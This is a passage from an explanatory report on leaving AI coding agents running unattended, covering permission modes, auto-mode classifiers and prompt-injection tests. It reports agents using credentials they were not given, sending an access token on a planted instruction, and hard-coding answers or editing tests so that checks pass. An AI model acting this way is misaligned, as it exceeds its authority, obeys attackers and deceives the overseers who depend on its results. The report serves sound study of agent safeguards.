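- a refused request, with an off-limits older route that would still work
- an expired token, with a more powerful one lying in a nearby file and a destructive shortcut in the documentation
- an instruction planted in material the agent had to read
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model) faced all four with permission prompts turned off. Some runs had no rules file, some had a one-page file with a rule against the temptation, and some had a neutral file of about the same length.

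Agents rarely tried to cross a line. Behind the gate, they tried in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five runs were OpenCode's, and the gate blocked every request. These numbers are too small to show whether the file made a difference. Because of a script error, the gate was in place wherever it applied, with or without the rules file, so Dhuri couldn't measure how often an agent with only a rules file would have succeeded in crossing a line.

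The rules file seems to have had some influence on how OpenCode handled the powerful token. Without the file, the agent used the token in all five runs. With the file, which forbade using credentials it hadn't been given for the task, the token never reached the service. In one of the five runs with the rules file, however, OpenCode still took an administrator's token from a backup file and tried to use it on the destructive route, and only the gate stopped it.

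Qu and colleagues found a larger effect from written instructions. In matched scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left the permitted scope unstated, and in none when the prompt stated it, so a developer should say what is off limits. But the researchers suspect the agent was matching its actions to the wording rather than working out the boundaries for itself. If so, it may still overstep in a situation the developer didn't think to mention. At Replit, repeated instructions did not keep the agent within a much simpler boundary.

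Rules can have side effects too. Dhuri's file included a one-line instruction to protect against repeated requests. Codex applied it to parts of the projects where the task didn't require it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents in that part of the experiment barely changed.

A gate blocks only the actions somebody listed in advance, but it blocks them regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. An individual developer can get the same effect from a firewall, a read-only database login or a token with narrow rights, which the PocketOS token lacked.

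In Dhuri's own set-up, the script accidentally left API keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four while listing its environment, but none used a key belonging to another company.

### Who can write what the agent reads

Prompt injection lets people other than the owner steer the agent, and the chance of that depends on who can write the text it reads. In a private repository with one developer, strangers' text arrives mainly through web pages and outside libraries. On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue or comment on a pull request, so an agent that answers bug reports every hour reads whatever the project's users send.

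Holloran lists both comments from strangers and tokens leaking into transcripts as "the trust boundary I got wrong". Some developers let the agent work only on issues they have labelled themselves. This helps, but a stranger may still add a comment after the owner labels an issue and before the agent reads it that night.

The most detailed published success rates for attacks on current coding tools come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, in July 2026. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times against each configuration. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

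With auto mode on, the three Claude models tested (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) resisted every attack. In bypass mode, the average success rate against Claude models was 0.09%, or about two successes if all three models faced the full set. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 5.83% of attacks succeeded when a second model reviewed its actions and 19.03% succeeded when it had full access.

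Anthropic published these results to support its product, but the design didn't obviously favour Claude. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which if anything might have made them more effective against newer Claude models. The comparison leaves out the protections in each company's browser extension, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time the results appeared, and both companies have since released newer models.

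The rates are per attack, so an agent that reads strangers' text every night may face the risk many times. At a 5.83% success rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attacks succeeds is about 45%. Real attacks wouldn't be independent, since somebody who finds one that works can use it again. Attacks designed after studying one developer's setup might also succeed more often than a fixed set prepared against another model.

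Dhuri's experiment included a simpler test, in which material the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the agent's access token to another address. With no gate in place, agents sent the token in 2 of 15 runs. In one of those runs, OpenCode said in its closing message that the instruction was worth flagging, but that it had complied because the address was on the same machine. The owner of an unattended overnight run would read that message in the morning, after the agent had sent the token.

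## Who approves each action when nobody is present

An agent in an open terminal session waits at a permission prompt until somebody answers, so one prompt can stop an overnight run for the rest of the night. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the drawback of its default permission mode was that developers couldn't start a large task and walk away.

In headless runs, Claude Code refuses actions that need approval instead of waiting, and on 6 November Anthropic added a setting that does the same in terminal sessions. This keeps the run from stalling but leaves the refused step undone. Developers get around this with narrow allow rules, rules broad enough to approve nearly any command, bypass mode, or a second model that decides for them.

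In November 2026 Claude Code's main settings worked as follows:

| Setting | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode, open terminal | Reading project files, read-only commands, and anything an allow rule covers | The agent waits for an answer |
| Manual mode, headless | The same | Claude Code denies them |
| `acceptEdits` | Also file edits and common file commands, such as copying and deleting, inside the project folder | The agent waits, or in a headless run Claude Code denies them |
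| `dontAsk` | The same as Manual mode | Claude Code denies them |
| Auto mode | Also edits inside the project folder and whatever the second model allows | Claude Code blocks them, and the agent looks for another way |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | Claude Code denies a few dangerous deletions, in a terminal after a two-minute prompt |

### Narrow and broad allow rules

An allow rule names a tool and, usually, the commands it covers. For example, `Bash(npm test)` lets Claude Code run a JavaScript project's tests, and nothing else, without asking. A bug fix like the one in auth.ts needs little beyond that rule and permission to edit files. If the developer combines narrow rules with `dontAsk` mode, the run never waits for input. Anthropic suggests this mode for CI and restricted environments. But the developer has to predict which commands the task will need, and an agent that needs a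 different one during the night can't run it before morning.

Broad allow rules spare developers from guessing which commands an agent will need. For example, `Bash(python:*)` approves every command that begins with `python`. Because a Python program can delete files, contact a website or start other programs, this rule approves almost anything. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by hand as of June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules for Python or similar programs, which it considers essentially equivalent.

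It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of those with a rule, about half did, or roughly a quarter of active users. Broad rules were much rarer in the published setups that Kapner and colleagues examined, but a developer's personal settings don't appear in a public repository.

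OpenAI has seen the same habit in its internal use of Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".

A developer may click "don't ask again" to get through a busy afternoon, and the saved rule can still apply to an unattended run that night. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue.

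### Bypass mode

Bypass mode lets the agent act without asking for approval, so the developer doesn't have to predict which actions it will need. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode. That figure excludes headless runs and includes sessions where the developer is present, so it doesn't measure unattended use.

The repomirror team used bypass mode for its overnight loops. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which compared two agents on automated machine-learning experiments, also ran Claude Code in bypass mode. It ran Codex with approvals set to "never" and a sandbox that limited where it could write. Neither agent would stop to ask for approval, but bypass mode alone does not restrict what an agent can do.

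Even in bypass mode, Claude Code checks for a few especially dangerous deletions. If it recognises a command that would delete the developer's home folder, for example, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers in time, Claude Code denies the command and the agent carries on. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further such deletions immediately. Anthropic designed the check to protect important folders on the computer, so it wouldn't protect a production database in the cloud.

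### How carefully people approve

Removing permission prompts reduces safety less if people rarely read them. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but the two decisions are different. A developer who rejects a plan may only want changes to it (the option in Claude Code reads "No, keep planning"), while a request to run the tests usually leaves less to discuss.

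In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs looked more closely at four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

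Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to scrutinize them less, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. These percentages are only a rough guide because the developers reported their own habits and the sample isn't representative. Only 20% said they logged or audited agent actions, which would help them find a bad decision the next morning.

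### A second model in place of the user

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer an AI guardrail as the only alternative to constant prompts. Claude Code's version, auto mode, first applies the developer's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. A second model, the classifier, reviews the rest, mainly shell commands and network requests, by comparing what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do.

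The classifier works in two stages. A fast check gives a yes or no answer, and if it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the action before deciding. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores broad allow rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply.

By default the classifier stops an agent from deploying to production, searching stored credentials for a usable token, or running Terraform plans that destroy resources. The accidents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club involved actions of this kind, though auto mode might not have prevented them. The classifier also stops an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, which h0bb3's agents did all night. A developer who wants agents to work that way has to authorise it explicitly.

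When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval. A session left open overnight can therefore stall waiting for an answer, unless the developer has set Claude Code to deny such requests.

In a headless run, nobody is present to approve actions. At launch, Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. Anthropic had changed this by November. It now says that Claude Code still refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. A few mistaken blocks no longer make the developer lose a night's work, but an agent that repeatedly attempts forbidden actions can now continue until morning.

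The classifier also enforces limits that the developer states in the conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation at each check, so it can't enforce a limit that Claude Code has dropped while summarising a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must be guaranteed.

### The study with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

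The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the tester blocked one that auto mode allowed. From these figures one can work out how much the testers would have added to auto mode:

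- 1,053 − 937 = 116 commands that auto mode missed
- 116 − 6 = 110 commands that both auto mode and the tester missed

About one dangerous command in ten would therefore have got past both.

Anthropic, which sells auto mode, commissioned the study. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a bad decision couldn't damage anything they cared about. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners adjust their scrutiny to the importance of the task and the consequences of an action, so the same testers might well have caught more on a laptop containing their own files. The low stakes don't explain the decline within a session, however, since they were the same throughout.

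People did better in an experiment that had fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant that attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its assigned task. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Some of these were fairly harmless, such as buying $12 travel insurance, so the result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%.

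One of Yan's other two groups set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which in an overnight run would leave the decision to a person who is asleep. In the other group, a model referred ten of the actions to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants approved those seven 46% of the time. If nobody had answered and each missing answer had counted as a refusal, the assistant would have done none of the seven, but it would also have skipped three actions the task required.

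Anthropic also examined real-world sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because the two groups of users may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

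### Auto mode's error rates

Auto mode can be better than an inattentive person at approving actions and still not be safe enough to leave unattended overnight. In Anthropic's test at launch, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Anthropic also tested it on 10,000 ordinary tool calls from employees' sessions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, a night with 1,000 tool calls would include about four mistaken blocks. The fast check alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the slower check made mistaken blocks far less common, and Anthropic accepted that it would also let more overreaching actions through.

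In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Vague instructions are therefore riskier overnight, when the developer isn't there to correct a misunderstanding.

Outside researchers have reported much worse results on harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 prompts that deliberately left the permitted scope or the level of risk unclear. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate as high as 81% from outside testing, though this isn't an estimate for everyday work. Both sets of results are now dated, because Anthropic has since moved the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 by default and changed its rules. In a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company,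 Anthropic reduced the miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%.

Much of the favourable evidence still comes from tests that Anthropic ran or paid for. Willison (2026) wrote that he would like to believe Anthropic's prompt injection results but wanted more independent confirmation.

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement on bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It says the mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". A developer who is asleep can't provide that review. If a run could reach a production database, removing that access before going to bed would be safer than relying on the classifier.

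The 17% miss rate applies only when an agent attempts something it shouldn't. Such attempts may be rare on an ordinary night, but a single missed deletion could cause serious damage.

### Codex's Auto-review

Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, examines only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A separate agent reviewed the remaining 720 and approved 713. Codex found a safer alternative to four of the seven rejected actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

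In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. This result doesn't show that Auto-review is more reliable than Anthropic's auto mode, because OpenAI used synthetic cases, while Anthropic used 52 cases from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of security.

Three stops in 10,000 actions is far fewer than 720, but a single stop can still end a night's work. If stops occurred independently at that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would have about a 26% chance of being stopped at least once. Codex also stops automatically after repeated denials. A developer can avoid these interruptions by setting approvals to "never", but *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, notes that this leaves nothing to review. The sandbox is then the main limit on what the agent can do.

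## How unattended work is checked, and what happens to the code

Auto mode and Auto-review check whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the code is good, so an agent could spend all night making worthless changes without triggering a block. A loop needs a separate check to decide whether to continue, stop or propose a change. The newsletter article *Most Developers Do Not Need Agent Loops Yet* (AlphaSignal, 2026) argues that this check must be able to reject work while the developer is away.

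### Tests and type checks

When a test fails, the test command exits with an error code, which a script can read without a model. Tests catch crashes, wrong results, and changes that break older features, but only in the cases they cover.

An agent can pass tests without solving the problem. StrongDM, a software company that tried to build programs without writing any code by hand, found that its agent took shortcuts such as `return true`, which passes a narrow test whatever the function is supposed to do. An agent that can edit the tests can rewrite them to match faulty code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents in an environment where they could easily cheat by hard-coding answers or editing the test files, and both Codex and Claude Code explicitly cheated in some runs.

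Making the test files read-only prevents the editing, but the agent can still write code that works only in the tested cases. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a hidden test might need all three in one query. The researchers then calculated:

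gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap grew with program length, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Changing the outer loop didn't remove the gap, which for Claude Code was between 43 and 48 points with a Ralph-style loop, an autoresearch-style loop and a more elaborate search.

In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The outer loop, a search method that some of the same researchers had developed, chose the lookup table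 because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate cheating was rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", but the term fits deliberate cheating, such as the lookup table, better than it fits the database.

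Adding visible tests of combined features helped in some cases. It cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task. Even a respected test suite can miss a whole category of faults. Carlini's C compiler passes a standard collection of more than 900 test programs, which checks only that valid programs run correctly, but it passed only 83.3% of the hidden tests in SpecBench. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two.

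Leaving a loop running longer can make the problem worse. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with their paper, agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. In 73.8% of cases, the code ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a full model. The gap between apparent and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Karpathy tested his 20 improvements on a larger model, which guards against this kind of false gain.

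A type checker examines code without running it and reports mismatches, such as text passed to a function that expects a number. It can find faults in code that no test reaches, but it can't show whether the program does the right thing. An agent can often suppress a reported mismatch with a cast, an instruction to treat a value as a different type. Dex Horthy, who founded HumanLayer and ran the six-hour refactoring of August 2025, says in his keynote *Harness Engineering is not Enough* that models add casts and unnecessary error handlers just to get the test to pass (Horthy, 2026).

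### Checking against a reference program

If a program already does the job, the agent can compare its own results with that program's as often as needed. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a strong check of this kind. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Its main results had to match those of CLASS, a program cosmologists already use for this, to within 0.1%, which is about how closely CLASS agrees with the other standard program, CAMB.

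In a program that runs in stages, a small error in an early stage can change the results of every later one. The agent could compare its intermediate results with those from CLASS, the reference program, to find the stage where the two began to differ. An agent might cheat on this kind of comparison by calling the reference program or storing its answers. That was harder here because the new program also had to calculate how its results change with each input, which was the reason for writing it.

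Over a few days, Claude brought the program's various outputs within 1% of those from CLASS. But for a while it tested only one set of cosmological parameters, so it could have missed errors that appeared with other sets. It also spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. The program still doesn't match CLASS acceptably in every regime, and Mishra-Sharma says it isn't ready for production use.

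The suggested stop condition is weaker than the check. Mishra-Sharma recommends Anthropic's Ralph plugin because models sometimes stop early with an excuse, such as that it's getting late. The example command tells Claude to continue until it reaches 0.1% accuracy across the entire parameter range, for up to 20 iterations, and then print "DONE". The plugin would end the loop at "DONE" even if Claude hadn't reached that accuracy. A script that ran the comparison and stopped the loop only when every difference was small enough would be safer, provided the agent couldn't edit the script.

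The project wasn't one continuous unattended run. Mishra-Sharma checked on it by phone, and according to an earlier version of Anthropic's post *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), the agent stopped and needed restarting several times.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer that sees only the change, like the one in Holloran's system, can notice things that a test command can't, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded answer. Gabor and colleagues found that a model judge was highly effective at recognising clear cases of cheating and that hidden tests added little, but they used self-contained programming problems. In a larger program, two features may fail to work together because of code in files that the reviewer never sees. The reviewer could also approve a new function that duplicates one elsewhere in the program.

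Showing the reviewer more context can make its scores less reliable. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* cites research in which one model wrote and graded the work with shared context, and the scores it gave rose while the actual quality stalled or fell. A separate reviewer may not help much without a clear standard. AlphaSignal warns that an agent told only to "review this" is "a second optimist". Horthy doubts that reviewers can fix bad design, because a model that could recognize good code would probably have written it in the first place.

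Some developers have the second agent use the program instead of reading the code. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) reports a feature that failed completely even though all 38 of its unit tests passed. In Roy's system, an agent that knows nothing about how the feature works follows a list of things to try as a user. The list is hidden from the agent that wrote the feature, so that agent can't adapt its code to it.

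### Twelve sessions that never started

A check can also produce a wrong result because of an ordinary bug. Yuvanelis (2026), in *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?*, describes a scheduled job that was supposed to start coding agents overnight, push their commits to a remote repository and write a morning report. One morning the report was headlined "A quiet night" and noted that no project had tasks ready. Below that were twelve lines reporting that work had been committed but the push had failed. In fact two projects had tasks, but no agent had started, because the Claude program file had moved the day before and every launch failed with `claude: not found`.

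The job looked for unpushed work by comparing the latest commit on the agent's branch with the latest commit on the remote copy. Yuvanelis later reproduced the faulty test in a short script, which works like this:

1. `git rev-parse HEAD` returns the identifier of the latest commit on the agent's branch. No agent had run, so this was the commit the branch started from.
2. `git rev-parse 'night/work@{u}'` looks up the latest commit on the remote copy. The branch was new and had no remote copy, so the command failed.
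3. `2>/dev/null` throws away the error message.
4. `|| echo none` supplies the word "none" in place of the missing identifier.
5. `!=` checks whether the two results differ. A commit identifier is never "none", so they always differ on a new branch.
6. The script treats the difference as proof of unpushed work.

In the real job, this result triggered a push. The push also failed, because the job ran it from a working copy that Yuvanelis had barred from pushing. The job then added its line about committed work to the report, the same line it would have written if an agent had spent the hour coding.

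The job never marked a task as attempted, so it tried the same two projects six times and stopped only at its limit of twelve sessions. It checked once a minute whether each agent was still running, so every failed launch looked like a one-minute run. The headline was also wrong. The code suggests that the job counted sessions in one shell process and wrote the headline in another, where the count was still zero.

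The same line had appeared twelve times two nights earlier, after real coding sessions, and Yuvanelis hadn't questioned it. There is no record of whether those sessions produced any commits.

The repaired job saves the commit identifier before the agent starts and compares it with the one afterwards. If the identifier hasn't changed and less than 30 seconds have passed, the job reports a failed start. Yuvanelis tested this with `true`, a command that succeeds immediately and does nothing, and the script wrongly reported a failed start. If an agent works for several minutes without committing, the job still reports that it changed nothing, whatever stopped it, and a new commit proves only that the agent committed something.

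Yuvanelis advises developers to test an overnight report under conditions that should change its contents. Removing the agent's command, for instance, would have exposed this bug before the first real run. An agent wrote the fix the next night, and the night after that the job opened its first two merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests).

### What fifty published loops check

For *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Sandeco Macedo read all fifty entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of reusable loops, and recorded the main check in each.

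| Main check | Loops |
|---|---|
| A fixed check with a definite result, such as an exit code | 25 |
| A rule, such as a formatting or policy check | 10 |
| A slower real-world result, such as a deployment | 3 |
| A model acting as judge | 11 |
| A person | 1 |

70% of the loops relied mainly on a check that a program can run immediately, without a model's opinion. Most of the eleven loops with a model judge kept it separate from the agent that did the work. Macedo also found that 74% of the loops had named end states, such as success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or out of budget. Yuvanelis's job had no end state for an agent that failed to start.

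However, a person had to start 78% of the loops. Another 12% ran on a schedule and 10% responded to an event, so most weren't designed to start while the owner slept. Macedo was the only classifier, used one catalogue, and classified what the loops specify rather than how they perform. An exit code is also only as good as the test behind it, and Codex's lookup table passed a check of the strictest kind.

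### SlopCodeBench and code that agents keep extending

Code can pass every test and still be hard to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs, across 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from a specification. At each later one, it receives a new requirement and its existing code, but no record of the earlier conversation. A Ralph loop also starts each iteration without the earlier conversation, but the agents in this benchmark never see the tests used to grade their work.

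In one problem, the agent must build a tool for searching Python files, then add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. If it scatters assumptions about Python throughout the first version, it has a lot to rewrite later.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints (29 of 196). This standard is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one early mistake can cause every later checkpoint to fail. Without those older tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. It passed the tests of core behaviour at 66.8% of checkpoints, so it usually got the main feature working but missed less obvious requirements.

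Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, the researchers first give each function a weight:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each added "if" raises it. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has three simple functions with a mass of 20 each and one complicated function with a mass of 180. Its erosion is 180 ÷ 240, or 0.75.

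Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Opus had dropped Python's standard tool for reading command-line options and written the same pair of branches by hand for each of seven options.

The researchers compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python repositories:

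| Measure | Agents | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The last row is the least reliable comparison. A step for an agent is a new feature in a small program, while a step for a repository is the change between two sampled commits, often in a much larger program. The study also didn't include agents steered by a developer, so it can't show how much difference supervision would have made.

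High erosion also did not predict failure at the next checkpoint, as the correlation was almost zero. Erosion was weakly linked to the next checkpoint's cost, and the length of the code predicted both cost and failure better. The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last. This rise in cost is the clearer result, but the benchmark has only three to eight checkpoints, which is too short to show what happens after months.

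Asking for better code helped at first. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. But although the code started out better, in most cases it still got worse, and the share of checkpoints where GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two US government agencies and Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing AI models, helped fund the study.

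Newer models may do better. Horthy ran six of the problems, with 30 checkpoints, and Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed every test at ten of the checkpoints, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*. The sample is small and may be easier than the full set. All the models still accumulated defects as the problems went on. On separate tasks in the web framework Rails, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. The tests differ, but the results suggest that success on one-off tasks is a poor guide to how well an agent will work with its own code over time.

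Stricter grading lowers the scores on separate tasks too. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that gives no credit for a solution if it has a fault that would make a project's maintainer refuse to merge it. The best model at the benchmark's release, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition sells its own coding agent, Devin.

### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

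For three or four months, HumanLayer's team let agents build software with light supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the result was 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, including four separate processes that communicated in several different ways. HumanLayer gave up on the codebase and archived all of it.

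In the keynote, Horthy describes what appears to be the same experiment, which began in July 2025. Eventually the agents hit a fault they couldn't fix, however carefully the team prompted them. The site was down, and he had to search for the cause in code he had stopped reading three months earlier.

Horthy blames the way companies train coding models. A model earns a reward when the tests pass, but the problems caused by a bad design may not appear for months. *Can software factories actually work?*, a newsletter from PostHog, which sells tools to developers, quotes him as saying that "there is no penalty for eroding codebase maintainability". He also argues that agents copy the patterns they find in a repository, so bad code makes more bad code likely.

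This is one team's account of an experiment with 2025 models, and the team left the bad code in on purpose. HumanLayer sells software that helps people direct agents in large codebases, so Horthy benefits if developers agree with him. His team now sends small changes straight to an agent. For larger ones, people first agree on the behaviour, the architecture and the main functions, and read the code afterwards.

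### Ronacher's case against loops for lasting code

Ronacher reaches a similar view because local defences pile up when a loop fixes one bug after another. For example, if a program crashes because a saved record has no date, an agent in a loop might add a line that fills in today's date whenever one is missing. The next agent might find another part of the program that can't handle the invented date and add a second workaround. Each fix passes the tests. Ronacher would rather change the program so that nobody can save a record without a date, which makes both workarounds unnecessary. He says models rarely write code like that, even with a lot of steering.

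He thinks the code from hands-off sessions in Claude Code is worse than what he and others produced the previous autumn. SlopCodeBench partly supports this. Average erosion rose slightly from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7, but it fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5. The decline he describes may therefore be specific to some models or to the way he works.

Ronacher recommends loops where the agent transforms existing code, as in a port, or where nobody needs to keep what it writes. An agent can try ways to make a program faster, measure each one and throw away the failures. It can also look for security holes or explore a research question and report back. He doesn't insist on a strict test for such work. A model's opinion may be enough, as long as it provides a useful reason for another attempt.

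Ronacher also worries that developers will come to depend on agents to maintain code they no longer understand, and may then lose access to those agents or be unable to afford them. He has a stake in Pi, a harness on which some developers build loops, and wants it to support experiments with loops without encouraging uncontrolled ones.

### Better results from planned and tested work

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) shows that the way developers organise agents can improve the results. In the paper's system, a manager agent works out which parts of a project depend on others and assigns them to several engineer agents. Each engineer has a separate copy of the code and must run the relevant tests before committing. The manager then merges the work, and an engineer whose change conflicts with the merged code has to fix it.

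The researchers compared this system with a single agent on writing Python libraries to pass a set of tests and on reproducing the code behind research papers.

| Task | Model | One agent | Manager and engineers | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0 times |
| Research papers | MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4 times |
| Research papers | GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7 times |
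| Python libraries | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3 times |
| Python libraries | MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8 times |
| Python libraries | GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 2.9 times |

The largest gains, 25.6 and 14.7 points, came from MiniMax, the weakest model when it worked alone. Claude gained about six points on each task. The system took longer than a single agent in every case, even though the engineers worked in parallel.

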